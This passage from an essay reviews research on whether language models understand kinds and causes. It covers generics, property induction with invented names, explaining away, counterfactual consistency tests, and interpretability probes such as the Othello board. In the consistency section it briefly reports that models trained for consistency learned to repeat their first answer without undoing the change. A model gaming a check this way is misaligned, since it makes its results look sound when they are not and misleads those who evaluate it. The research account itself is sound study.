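which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. Nouns were closer to their principled properties than to their statistical ones, but this difference largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for prevalence.

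They questioned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly, using the same wording as for people and averaging 15 answers to each question. After controlling for prevalence, GPT-3.5's answers barely separated the two kinds of property (t = 2.05), while GPT-4's separated them clearly (t = 5.18). Here t is the size of an effect divided by its uncertainty, and researchers usually count values above about 2 as evidence of a real effect. GPT-4's answers about individual nouns also correlated more strongly with people's (0.61) than did those of GPT-3.5 (0.49) or the older models (no more than 0.28).

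The older models, including BERT, may have learned more than this measure could reveal. The similarity between two vectors is a single number that takes no account of the word "because", so it is just the sort of association that Prasada thought was inadequate. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both answered the same questions, so the method doesn't explain the difference between those two models.

GPT-4's success is good evidence that a system can learn the distinction without the innate structure Prasada had in mind. It doesn't quite show that text alone is enough, because GPT-4's developers had also tuned it on people's ratings of its answers. Hu and colleagues say it is unknown what allowed GPT-4 to succeed.

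Hu and colleagues published the paper online in July 2026, but they had presented it at a 2024 conference and tested no model newer than GPT-4.

Abassy and colleagues tested more recent models, up to Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 84 generics that Prasada's group had published in 2013. They asked the models how characteristic each property was of its kind, and all twelve gave higher ratings to the properties with a principled connection. A harder test compared statements like "ducks lay eggs", where only some members have a principled property, with statements like "cars have radios", where most members have a merely common one. When the researchers controlled for prevalence, seven of the twelve models reliably rated the first group as more characteristic. The two newest models rated it more than three points higher on a seven-point scale, whereas a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights rated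 the second group slightly higher.

These ratings are easier to get right than the ones GPT-4 gave. The question included an explanation of the difference between properties a kind is disposed to have and properties that are merely common, so a model only had to apply it. The 84 statements have also been in print since 2013.

But the models seemed to use the distinction even when they weren't asked about it. When Abassy and colleagues asked whether a sentence was acceptable, most of the larger models rejected "Canadians are right-handed", as people do, although most Canadians are right-handed. For most of the larger and newer models, prevalence and cue validity explained between 3% and 24% of the variation in these judgments. Adding the models' own ratings of how characteristic and how striking each property was raised this to between 33% and 50%, with the ratings of how striking it was contributing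 very little.

### Robins, sparrows and whales

We can also find out what a thinker believes holds of a kind by telling it something new. People who hear that robins have sesamoid bones expect sparrows to have them too, but are much less sure about whales. Psychologists call this kind of inference *property induction*. They choose an unfamiliar property so that participants have to rely on what they know about the animals. The four-year-olds made the same kind of inference when they decided how a shark breathes because it shared the name "fish" with another animal.

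Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, studied how property induction develops while a model learns to predict text. They invented eight things with names such as "bisder" and "ruper", and gave them nonsense properties such as "chubbles bragely". They arranged the things in a family tree with two halves, each split into two pairs. Things closer together in the tree shared more properties. Two things in the same pair shared six, while things from opposite halves shared only two.

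The researchers never described the tree. They wrote sentences that each gave one thing one property, and mixed these into the ordinary text that two small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, were still learning from. The new sentences made up roughly 2–4% of the text in each batch. One thing also had an extra property, q, which the sentences never gave to its closest relative, the target. Six more distant things each had an extra property of their own, c₁ to c₆. The researchers then measured

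log P(q | target) − ⅙ × [log P(c₁ | target) + … + log P(c₆ | target)],

and averaged it over several ways of phrasing the sentence. A positive number means that the model expects the target to share its closest relative's property more than it expects it to share those of distant things.

The number was positive for both models, although no sentence in their training data gave the target any of the seven properties. When the researchers repeated the training without the shared properties, the preference disappeared. The models had therefore grouped things by their shared properties and used those groups to predict a new property.

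Models with more prior training on ordinary text did this more strongly. Larger models did it more weakly when given the same number of sentences, perhaps because they could memorise each fact instead of grouping the things. Sobotka and colleagues found that larger models did memorise the facts faster, which fits this explanation. But developers normally give larger models more data, so the result doesn't mean today's leading models are worse at property induction.

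The models also lost both the facts and the guesses based on them within a few hundred training steps once the researchers stopped including the sentences. A child who understood what bisders were would presumably remember them longer, though she might not if she had only ever heard nonsense about them.

### Why researchers invent names

With robins and sparrows, a model might not need to infer anything. Its training text may include an anatomy book that lists which birds have sesamoid bones, or thousands of sentences that mention robins and sparrows together. No book describes the bones of a bisder, so a correct answer about one has to come from what the researchers told the model and more general knowledge.

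Invented names can still carry clues. Sobotka and colleagues used a program to make up names, and it produced "cokol", which is close to *sokol*, the Czech word for falcon. They reduced this problem by comparing only the last word of each property and by repeating the experiment with fresh vocabularies. Swapping the names around also helps, because a model's bias toward one name then gives it no advantage.

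*WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) uses invented names to test whether models can learn about a thing from a connecting word such as "because" or "although". If Lucy says, "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes," we can infer that wugs are leafy vegetables. We can infer the same from "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes." Other questions are about which of two invented festivals started first, or whether daxes are a kind of wug.

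The test had 8,880 questions, made from 740 statements in 12 phrasings each, and guessing would get half of them right. Most of the 17 models did better than guessing on "because" and similar words, but all of them did about as well as guessing on words such as "although". The best model overall had extra training on written-out reasoning, but this didn't help it with "although".

Brubaker and colleagues then replaced the invented names with real ones, as in "Because I love fruits, I prefer mangos to kale." Scores rose, and larger models did better than smaller ones, although size had made no clear difference with invented names. A model can answer that mangos are fruits without using the sentence, because it has already learned that fact, and larger models have learned more such facts. If the researchers had used only real names, they might have concluded that larger models were better at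 understanding "because".

An invented name doesn't rule out every shortcut. In the festival questions with connecting words like "before" or "afterwards", always choosing the first festival mentioned would score 92.5%. The largest model in the study had only 14 billion weights, so the poor results on "although" may not apply to current models. They are still a warning that a model can use "although" correctly in its own sentences without being able to learn from a sentence in which someone else uses it.

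*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests with similar aims from BabyLM, a competition to train models on small amounts of text. One, COMPS, checks whether a model attributes a category's properties to a newly named member, and whether mentioning unrelated things leads to errors. If a wug is a kind of duck and a dax is a kind of gorilla, the model should attribute webbed feet to the wug, even when the dax was mentioned last.

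The other test, EWoK, keeps familiar words but changes the context. Take the sentence "the milk is warm". A model should find it more likely after reading that the milk had been on the stove than after reading that it had been in the fridge:

P(warm | stove) > P(warm | fridge).

People may write about warm milk more often than cold milk, but this affects both sides of the comparison equally, so it can't produce the right answer. Changing the context therefore controls for some of what an invented name controls for. It controls for less because a model may have read about milk on stoves many times, but it can't have read about this particular wug.

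### A taxonomy or a causal model

A *taxonomy* groups things into kinds, and those kinds into larger kinds. For example, birds and mammals are both animals. Someone who knew only the taxonomy could answer most of these questions. If a wug is a duck, and ducks have webbed feet, then a wug has webbed feet. Drawing that conclusion doesn't require knowing what webbed feet do or how a duckling develops them.

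The nonsense words show this most clearly. Nothing makes bisders chubble, yet the models still predicted that the bisder's closest relative would share this new property. One of these models had only 160 million weights. Small models are also good at identifying the category that listed items belong to. *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (Lepori, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) tested models with between one and seven billion weights. When the models were given four members of a category, such as four sports, other members became much more likely as the next word. The categories included birds, prime numbers and good personal qualities, and no hidden cause explains what prime numbers have in common.

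A defender of the models could reply that people often do no better. Gopnik and Nazzi's causal placeholder is just the assumption that *something* about tigers produces their stripes and their growl. A model might assume the same about bisders, but a model that had only grouped bisders with similar things would make the same guesses. The two models would answer differently if we asked about an intervention, such as whether teaching a ruper to do one thing that bisders do would make it do the others.

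I think Hu and colleagues go too far in treating GPT-4's ratings as proof that a system can learn "sophisticated causal models" from language.

The phrase "because they are airplanes" gives a formal explanation. A model can accept it as the reason airplanes have wings, and reject it as the reason they carry passengers, without knowing what would happen to an airplane that lost its wings or its passengers. The ratings are evidence that GPT-4 had learned which properties belong to a kind. That general relation is worth knowing, but to test whether GPT-4 had also learned a causal relation, we would have to ask it what depends on the wings.

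Children who hear the same generic can also agree that a property belongs to a group but disagree about its cause. Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, used generics to tell 240 children aged four to nine about an unfamiliar social group. The children always thought the properties were more than an accident. But the four- and five-year-olds thought the group's members had learned them from other people, while the older children attributed them to upbringing or biology, depending on the property.

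The older children's answers suggest that a better test would vary the property as well as the thing. If robins have an unusual bone, sparrows probably have it too. If robins have picked up a parasite from the worms in one garden, blackbirds that eat the same worms are more likely to have it than sparrows in another town, and perhaps so is the cat that eats the robins. A thinker with only a taxonomy would rank the animals in the same order for both properties. Sobotka and colleagues' models had no chance to learn different rankings, because their invented world had a single taxonomic tree and no relations such as who eats what.

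## Drawing causal inferences from a description

Suppose a doctor writes that a patient's temperature was 39.4°C, then adds that the thermometer had been lying on a radiator. A reader who suspected a fever should now be less sure of it, even though the doctor hasn't written that the patient is well, because the radiator could also explain the high reading. Psychologists call this inference *explaining away*. Someone who knew only which things occur together would tend to get it wrong, so researchers have used it to test whether language models reason about causes.

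### Two causes of one effect

Statisticians call an effect with two causes a *collider*, because two arrows meet at it in the diagram C₁ → E ← C₂. Suppose each cause is present half the time, whether or not the other is. Each, when present, produces the effect with probability 0.8, and nothing else produces it. If both are present, the effect is absent only when both fail to produce it, so the effect's probability is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96.

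The four combinations of causes are equally likely, so the overall probability of the effect is ¼ × (0 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.96) = 0.64. We can then work out how likely the first cause is once we know that the effect has occurred, and again once we know that the second cause is present too:

P(C₁ | E) = ¼ × (0.8 + 0.96) / 0.64 = 0.69

P(C₁ | E and C₂) = 0.96 / (0.96 + 0.8) = 0.55.

The probability of the first cause therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.69 when we learn that the effect occurred, then falls to 0.55 when we learn that the second cause was present. It stays a little above 0.5 because the effect is more likely with two causes than with one. If we had learned instead that the second cause was absent, the probability would have risen to 1, because nothing else could have produced the effect.

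The result depends on the direction of the arrows. Suppose instead that half of a doctor's patients have flu, flu causes a fever and a cough with probability 0.8 each, and nothing else causes either. The table shows how learning that one outer variable is present changes the probability of the other.

| | Two causes of one effect | Two effects of one cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| We don't know about the middle variable | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.4 → 0.8 |
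| We know the middle variable is present | 0.69 → 0.55 | 0.8 → 0.8 |

In both columns, each outer variable is associated with the middle one. A learner that stored only these associations would have no reason to treat the columns differently.

These questions are about observations, the lowest of Pearl's three levels, so a learner with enough records of readings, fevers and radiators could answer them by counting. The experiments give participants only sentences about what causes what, not records, so they have to infer the answers.

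Cruz, Hahn and colleagues note in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (2020) that when people learn one cause of an observed effect was present, they judge another possible cause less likely, but they adjust less than the causal structure predicts.

### Forty-eight students and four models

The human answers in the main comparisons come from an experiment in *Failures of explaining away and screening off*. Rehder and Waldmann taught 48 students a small causal system about society, the economy or the weather. In one version, high urbanization causes high social mobility because cities offer opportunities, and low interest in religion also causes high social mobility because it leaves people free to be greedy. The students then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely one variable was given the others.

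The researchers chose topics that students knew little about, and told some of them that urbanization *lowers* mobility. The students' answers didn't depend much on the topic or on which version they were told, so the students seem to have used what they had just learned. They showed only weak "explaining away": when they knew the effect had occurred, learning that one cause was present made them think the other was only slightly less likely. They also thought one cause was more likely when the other was present, even when they knew nothing about the effect. Rehder and Waldmann call this the "rich-get-richer" principle.

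*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) tested four models, now old, on the same questions. All four rated the effect as more likely when more causes were present, but their other answers differed. The middle columns of this table show how each model changed its estimate of how likely one cause was when told that the other was present.

| | Effect known to be present | Effect unknown | Correlation with students |
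| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | Fell slightly | Rose | – |
| GPT-4o | Fell most | Fell slightly | 0.63 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Fell | Hardly changed | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5 | Rose | Rose more than students' | 0.46 |
| Gemini Pro | Rose | Rose more than students' | 0.37 |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro answered as if they had learned only which things occur together. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more strongly than the students did. This difference may be partly because the models typed a number, while the students moved a slider that started at 50, which could have kept the students' answers near the middle.

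The language models apparently also used what they had learned in training about cities, religion and interest rates, in addition to the information in the prompt. Dettki and colleagues fitted a causal model to each set of answers and estimated how strongly each cause seemed to produce the effect, on a scale from −3 to 3. The two causes differed in strength by 0.12 for the average student and by at least 0.45 for the language models. The strengths also varied more for the language models from one version of the story to another. We therefore can't tell from these answers how much the models inferred from the stated causes and how much they took from training.

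### More models and stricter rules

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, repeated the comparison with more than 20 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the same students' answers. They varied three things, which gave eight conditions:

- The variables had either meaningful names or random strings of ten characters, such as "u8jzPde0Ig".
- The prompt was either plain or padded with irrelevant text, such as dummy Latin or a sentence from one of the other stories.
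- The model either answered at once or wrote out its reasoning first.

To summarise each set of answers, they fitted a formula in which m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the two causes and b is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. When both causes are present, the probability of the effect is

1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)(1 − m₂),

and the formula leaves out the factor for any cause that is absent. They measured how strictly a participant followed the stated rule by subtracting b from the average of m₁ and m₂. In the worked example above, this gives 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. A participant who thought that the stated causes always worked and that nothing else did would score 1.

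Most of the models scored higher than the students, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored close to 1. Most also explained away more strongly than the students and treated the two causes as independent when given no information about the effect. The researchers measured explaining away as the probability of the first cause when the second is absent minus its probability when the second is present. This difference is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45 in the worked example and was about 0.1 for the students.

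The students weren't necessarily reasoning badly. If other things could easily have produced the effect, finding one cause should make little difference to how likely the other is. With m₁, m₂ and b all at 0.5, the two probabilities are 0.60 and 0.54, so even a perfect reasoner would explain away by only 0.06. But unmentioned causes probably don't account for the whole gap, because the causal model that the 2025 study fitted to the students allows for them, and a rough calculation from its average settings still gives about 0.18, more than the students showed.

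Following the stated rule strictly can also be a mistake. Suppose we tell a model that flu and a reaction to a new drug both cause fevers, and that a feverish patient doesn't have flu. If the model follows the rule strictly, it will conclude that the patient is reacting to the drug, even though fevers have many other causes. Dettki and colleagues warn that rule-like reasoning may fail in such cases, but they also point out that their prompts didn't specify whether to ignore unmentioned causes. The models may have treated the task as a puzzle, while the students may have treated it as a description of a real society.

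### When the names mean nothing

The random names test whether the inference depends on the label. A model's training data contains a lot about urbanization but nothing about "u8jzPde0Ig". If the model still explains away when the names are random, it must be using the sentences that state what causes what, not just repeating remembered facts like a "causal parrot".

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave much the same pattern of answers in all eight conditions. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was inconsistent when it answered immediately and much more consistent when it wrote out its reasoning. The older and smaller models were generally more sensitive to the changes.

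Irrelevant text in the prompt caused more trouble. Many models explained away less, and more of them let one cause affect their estimate of the other, though still less than the students did without irrelevant text. The fitted formula also described the models' answers less well, especially when the names were random too. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they largely returned to the original pattern of explaining away. Since this helped, and the irrelevant text removed no information, these look like failures of performance rather than competence. The students never saw random names or irrelevant text, so people might have coped worse than the models.

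(The 2026 study found no significant differences between the three topics, which seems to conflict with the 2025 finding that models used their knowledge of them. But the later test compared each model's whole spread of answers on each topic. The spreads could match even if the answers to particular questions had changed.)

The best results are good evidence that some models can reason from a stated causal structure. These models may have learned the method from statistics textbooks, as students do, but applying a general method to new variables takes more than recalling a memorised fact.

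The same results don't support the argument from correct use to causal understanding. If a model reasons equally well about urbanization and u8jzPde0Ig, then its ability to use the word "urbanization" correctly in running text contributed nothing to the inference, and its answers don't show what it understands by the word.

### Changing something and changing it back

Another kind of test asks whether a model can change a situation and then restore it. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, call this *double counterfactual consistency*. The model goes through three steps:

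1. It answers an ordinary question.
2. It invents a change to the situation and answers the question again.
3. It undoes the change and answers a third time.

The model passes if its first and third answers match. Researchers don't have to know the right answer to the second question, so they can run the test on any set of problems.

In one problem, a woman on holiday uses an ounce of sunscreen for every hour outdoors, spends four hours a day outdoors for eight days, and buys sunscreen in eight-ounce bottles. Qwen3 8B correctly answered that she needs four bottles. It then changed the rate to an ounce every two hours and answered two. To undo this change, it restored the hourly rate but also doubled the size of the bottles, so it answered two again instead of the original four.

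Lin and colleagues tested six small, freely available models. On school mathematics problems, most were accurate more often than they were consistent, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had memorised answers. On short computer programs, the models were generally more consistent than accurate. The researchers also had the models keep trying until their first and third answers agreed, which took 3.97 attempts on average. Retrying mostly improved scores on school problems with an added condition or irrelevant facts, but had mixed results on altered computer programs.

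The failures may be weaker evidence of poor causal reasoning than Lin and colleagues suggest. In the sunscreen problem, Qwen correctly worked out the consequences of each change, including the unwanted one. Its mistake was in writing the third question. Phi-4 made a similar mistake in a problem about toys, where it restored the total but also changed the number of stuffed animals. Undoing a change requires keeping everything else as it was, but a careless writer could fail to do this and still understand how the quantities depend on one another.

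A model can also pass a consistency test without reasoning well. When Lin and colleagues rewarded models for being consistent, they had to stop training early because a model could otherwise learn to repeat its first answer. In an example they describe from training Llama 3.2 3B for longer, the model's third question didn't undo the change at all, but the model still repeated its first answer. Giving the model each question separately would prevent this shortcut but would take more computation.

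The larger problem is that a model can answer consistently and still be wrong about causes. Suppose its answers treat paracetamol as raising a fever. They put a patient's temperature at 38°C, at 39°C if he took paracetamol, and at 38°C if he then hadn't taken it after all. The first and third answers match, so the model passes the consistency test.

### When the prompt leaves out the causes

Some newer tests make the model supply the causal relations itself. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short scenes with two possible endings. In one scene, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. In another version, one word is changed so that the soup is on the table, and it should get colder. The scene does not include the fact that stoves heat only what is on them.

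People chose the better ending 71% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%. Guessing would give 50%. Both people and models did well when the soup was on the stove and often failed when it was on the table. They did better on the reverse question, where they were told that the soup got colder and had to choose where it had been. In a second group of 70 people, many repeated their mistakes when they saw the same question again, and some defended them, so the human errors weren't just lapses of attention.

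It is hard to treat a mistake about the soup as proof that a model doesn't know what stoves do, because people who presumably do know made the same mistake. The results also mean that a correct answer to the easy version isn't enough to show that a model knows how a stove heats soup, because a strong association between stoves and warmth gives the same answer.

In *CausalFlip*, Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) tried to make such associations misleading. They paired questions about the same events that have opposite answers, such as whether rising umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon season (no) and whether the monsoon season will cause both (yes). They trained a model on one question from each pair and tested it on the other, so a model that had learned to match wording would give the wrong answer.

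Training on answers alone worked poorly, and training on written causal steps worked better. But an irrelevant passage placed before those steps did more harm to a model that wrote them all out than to one whose training had gradually removed the steps. These results are useful evidence about how to train models but weaker evidence about what a model knows, because a model that knew umbrellas don't cause traffic jams could still have picked up the wrong habit from the training questions.

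*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) tests whether models can combine a causal link given in the prompt with one they have to supply. In one example, heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, and the question is whether heavy rain improves his health. The model has to add that vegetables are good for people. Without special training, GPT-4o and GPT-5 got between 60% and 75% of such questions right, where guessing would give 50%. They got at least 90% right when the prompt repeated something they had already learned, but only about half when it contradicted what they had learned.

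Some of the supposedly correct answers are debatable. One prompt says that heavy rain makes deserts expand and asks whether heavy rain promotes the growth of cacti. A model might accept the premise and still answer no because the rain would rot the cacti. A correct answer would be that the rain has two opposing effects, but the test allows only yes or no. The low scores on contradictory prompts therefore can't all count as failures to reason.

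The most open-ended of these tests uses questions such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become popular. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 such questions and asked six leading models to explain their answers. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 64.62%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.11%.

Half of the score measures how many of the causal steps extracted from an answer the answer itself clearly supports, which the researchers say isn't a full judgement of whether the steps are true. The other half measures how well the answer meets requirements written for that question, such as keeping to the premise and covering the main mechanisms. These figures therefore don't mean that GPT-5.5 was right about two-thirds of the time. Another language model, GPT-5.4, did all the marking and may have favoured answers like its own. The researchers don't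 report how people would score, and a person asked about a world without smartphones might well leave out more steps than GPT-5.5 did.

### Reasoning about causes and knowing them

Explaining away from a stated structure and knowing what causes fevers are separate abilities. A statistics student can reason correctly about a diagram of a disease she has never heard of, while an experienced nurse who knows a great deal about fevers may estimate probabilities poorly, as the 48 students did. When the prompt states the causes, a success shows that the model can work out what follows from them, but not that it could have supplied them itself. Step 3 of the argument from correct use is about fever's own causal relations, so a test of that step has to require the thinker to supply them.

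We could separate the two abilities by using the same inference in four versions:

| | The prompt states the causes | The prompt doesn't state the causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Familiar names** | The model can use the prompt or its own knowledge | The model must use its own knowledge |
| **Invented names** | The model must use the prompt | The model has nothing to use |

In the top-right version, we would say that a patient's thermometer reads 39.4°C and ask how likely a fever is. We would then add that the thermometer had been lying on a phone charger, and ask again. The prompt wouldn't mention that chargers get warm or that warmth affects thermometers. Fewer people have written about thermometers on chargers than on radiators, so the model would be less able to rely on a remembered example. In the bottom-left version, we would say that norbing and tassing each make a velk turn dark,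 and ask about norbing before and after saying that there had been some tassing. In the bottom-right version, we would ask the same questions without saying what makes a velk turn dark.

We would measure how far each answer fell:

P(first cause | effect) − P(first cause | effect and second cause).

In the worked example, the fall is 0.69 − 0.55 = 0.14. We don't have exact probabilities for real thermometers, so we would look for a clear fall rather than a particular number. There should be no fall at the bottom right. If there is, the model is responding to the form of the questions and not to any causes.

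The charger needs its own control, because people don't usually mention a charger unless it matters, and a model might lower its estimate just because the prompt mentions one. We could change one word, as Studdiford and Lupyan did with the soup, and say that the charger was unplugged. If the model lowered its estimate because of how the charger affects the reading, it should then go back to relying on the reading. We could also ask an intervention question, such as whether unplugging the charger would lower the patient's temperature.

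A model that did well with velks at the bottom left but badly with the thermometer at the top right could reason about causes but either didn't know those involved in fever or didn't use them. A model with the opposite results would know how chargers affect thermometers but have trouble applying the same reasoning to something unfamiliar. Dettki and colleagues' 2026 experiment covers the left-hand column, and the soup questions resemble the version at the top right, but neither study tests the same models on all four versions. Each concept would also need new questions, because a model that knows what a warm charger does to a thermometer might still not know what salt water does to iron.

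## What a model's internal states show

Any test has a limited number of questions, so a program could pass it by looking up each answer in a table. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined such a machine, which seems intelligent only because somebody has stored a suitable reply to everything anyone might say to it. With the right entries, it would answer questions about thermometers and phone chargers as well as a model that worked out what affects what.

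A table of stored answers would have to be enormous. If a hospital records 20 yes-or-no facts about each patient, a table with an entry for every combination needs 2²⁰ entries, or about a million. A causal model in which each fact depends directly on at most two others needs no more than 20 × 2² = 80 probabilities. So a table alone is an unlikely explanation when a language model answers many new questions well, as the better models did in the collider tests. But a language model can store a great many answers alongside any rules it has learned, and its answers may not reveal which it used. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* therefore study the calculations inside the model.

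### Reading a state and changing it

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces vectors, and these are the model's internal states. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from them. To probe for fever, they would run a model on many notes, label each note by whether the patient had a fever, and look for a vector w and a number b such that

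w · x + b

is positive when the state x comes from a note about a feverish patient and negative otherwise. If the probe also works on new notes, the states contain information about fever, or about something that goes with it, such as the word "shivering".

A model might not use the information found in its internal state. Similarly, a person's accent carries information about where she grew up, but she doesn't rely on her accent to know this. So researchers also change the state and observe how the output is affected.

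*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, describes a direction that Anthropic researchers found in the vectors of Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, but only weakly to other bridges. When the researchers held the direction's activation at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The direction therefore affects what the model writes, but this doesn't show whether the model could work out what would happen if one of the bridge's cables snapped.

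### Three levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and they distinguish three levels of it by what goes on inside the model:

- In *conceptual understanding*, one internal feature responds to the same thing under many descriptions, as with the bridge.
- In *state-of-the-world understanding*, the model has links between features that reflect facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco, and may update them as things change.
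- In *principled understanding*, a compact mechanism produces many facts from a rule, so the model doesn't have to store each one.

None of these levels requires causal knowledge. A model could link its feature for fever to its feature for paracetamol without representing which affects which. The third level comes closest to what a causal model does, but its main example is arithmetic.

Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers on a circle of 113, as we add hours on a clock, so that 55 + 71 = 13. There are 113² = 12,769 such sums, and the network trained on only some of them. It soon got those right but did badly on the rest, as a table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%. The researchers found that it had come to treat each number as an angle, and was combining angles with formulas such as

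cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

Disabling different parts of the network at different times also showed that the rule had developed gradually while the memorised answers were still there. The network's score on the training sums was close to perfect both before and after it switched from memorised answers to the rule, so nobody could have detected the switch from that score. The network learned the rule only when the training penalised large weights, which meant that storing many separate answers incurred a large penalty.

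### The board inside the Othello model

The best example of a model tracking a changing situation comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour several times, so a list of past moves doesn't directly give the current position.

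A team led by Kenneth Li trained a small language model to predict the next move from such lists, without giving it the board or the rules. The training data excluded every game that began with one particular opening, a quarter of all possible games. The model learned to produce legal moves reliably, even in games with that opening, so it wasn't just repeating games from its training.

Li's team then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Simple probes like the one above did badly, but more flexible ones had error rates as low as 1.7%. A flexible probe may compute part of the answer itself, so this left open how much the model had computed. Nanda's team later found that simple probes were almost perfectly accurate if they looked for "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black and white.

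Both teams also changed the states, Li's as if a disc had changed colour and Nanda's as if a disc had never been played. The model then chose moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. This is much stronger evidence than the legal moves alone. If the model had only stored links between lists of moves and next moves, nothing in it would stand for a single disc, so nobody could change one disc and get legal moves for the new position.

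However, Othello is a small, closed system. The board has 64 squares with three possible states each, the rules have no exceptions, and the list of moves contains everything needed to work out the position. A hospital note, by contrast, leaves out most of what affects a patient's temperature. Beckmann and Queloz warn against assuming that a model able to track an Othello board could also track the wider world.

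Nanda's team found that the model seemed to use its internal board less towards the end of a game, perhaps because simpler shortcuts work when few squares are left. Other researchers found rules inside the model that apply only to particular moves and squares. So even in this example, the model combines a general representation of the board with shortcuts.

### Whether a representation is enough

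A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that the model understands anything. Beckmann and Queloz consider a comparison with climate simulations. A simulation can contain jet streams even though no variable in the program represents them. A suitable classifier could find them, but nobody would say that the program understands jet streams.

Simple probes can read the board from the model's internal states, so the model has organised the information by square instead of mixing it together. The directions that represent neighbouring squares also lie near one another, roughly reproducing the grid. Changing the board state represented inside the model changes the moves it makes.

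The reply about the grid is the weakest, because Li's team found a fainter grid even when they replaced the model's states with random transformations of the moves. Beckmann and Queloz admit that some of the pattern may come from the method, and they didn't test whether the model uses the pattern. The reply about changing the state doesn't separate the two cases by itself, because changing the winds in a climate simulation would also change its forecast.

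The disagreement may be about what understanding adds to a representation. If it adds awareness, no probe could detect it. If understanding is the ability to work out what would and wouldn't change under an intervention, the test is whether the system can use the representation to do that. The Othello model can do so only for questions about which moves would be legal if the board were different, because moves are all it can produce. This ability is a small part of what we would expect from someone who understood the game, but a lookup table lacks it. It is also the right sort of evidence for people who think that a word's meaning is its conceptual role.

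### When the answer is worse than the state

A good representation doesn't guarantee a good answer, because a language model usually runs several mechanisms at once, which Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix". To add 36 and 59, for example, Claude 3.5 combined a rough estimate of the total with separate calculations of its last digits. In another case, researchers found a mechanism that handled the logic of an argument correctly, but other mechanisms that responded to the argument's content could outweigh it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument if the premises were silly.

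Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, argue that something similar happens with causal questions. They used yes-or-no questions from the CLADDER collection, each with a short passage that supplies the evidence. In 80 of them, the evidence contradicts common sense, for instance by implying that smoking prevents lung cancer. They tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from half a billion to 72 billion weights, and one model each from Mistral and DeepSeek. All nine models are now old.

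A simple probe of each model's internal states was trained only on questions where the evidence agreed with common sense, then tested on the 80 where it did not. For every model, the probe gave the answer the evidence supported at least 96.9% of the time. The models' own answers were right between 35% and 52.5% of the time, no better than guessing. For the largest model, the probe was right 100% of the time and the model's own answers were right 50% of the time.

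If the probe measured what it seemed to measure, the model had the correct information even when it gave these wrong answers. That would mean tests based only on answers can underestimate models as well as overestimate them. The usual worry is overestimation, since a model may give a right answer without understanding.

However, the questions came in pairs, one asking whether A causes B and the other whether B causes A, so the probe could have scored well by detecting only the order of A and B. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their label is partly confounded with the question's format, and they rely on further tests to show that the probe detects causal direction.

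In one of these tests, Ding and Zhang controlled for causal wording, using Qwen2.5 14B and 20 passages of each kind. After they removed words such as "causes" from passages in which A affected B, the probe still classified all 20 as causal. It classified none of the 20 as causal when they added "A causes B" to passages whose evidence contradicted it, so it wasn't just responding to causal words. But it also classified as causal all 20 passages in which A and B only shared a cause, and 11 of the 20 in which they were only correlated.

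Ding and Zhang blamed this on ambiguous passages and wrote six stricter sets of 24 passages each. These sets distinguished direct causes from shared causes and mere correlations, and some passages differed only in what they said about interventions. The probe and the model's own answers were both right every time, with the model answering "yes" for all 48 passages with a direct cause and "no" for the other 96. The test therefore shows no gap between the probe and the answers, although Ding and Zhang say that the gap survives. It is good evidence that the model can represent a stated causal direction, but it provides no evidence that the model fails to express that direction in its answers.

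They also took 42 questions that Qwen2.5 7B had got wrong and replaced its final state for each with its state for a common-sense question it had got right. This corrected 57% of the answers, compared with 31% when they used the state from a random question. But they made the swap after the model's last block of layers, when the only remaining step was to turn the state into a word. The model would then give its answer to the other question, which would sometimes also be right for the original one. Moving the state only along the direction they had identified made no clear difference.

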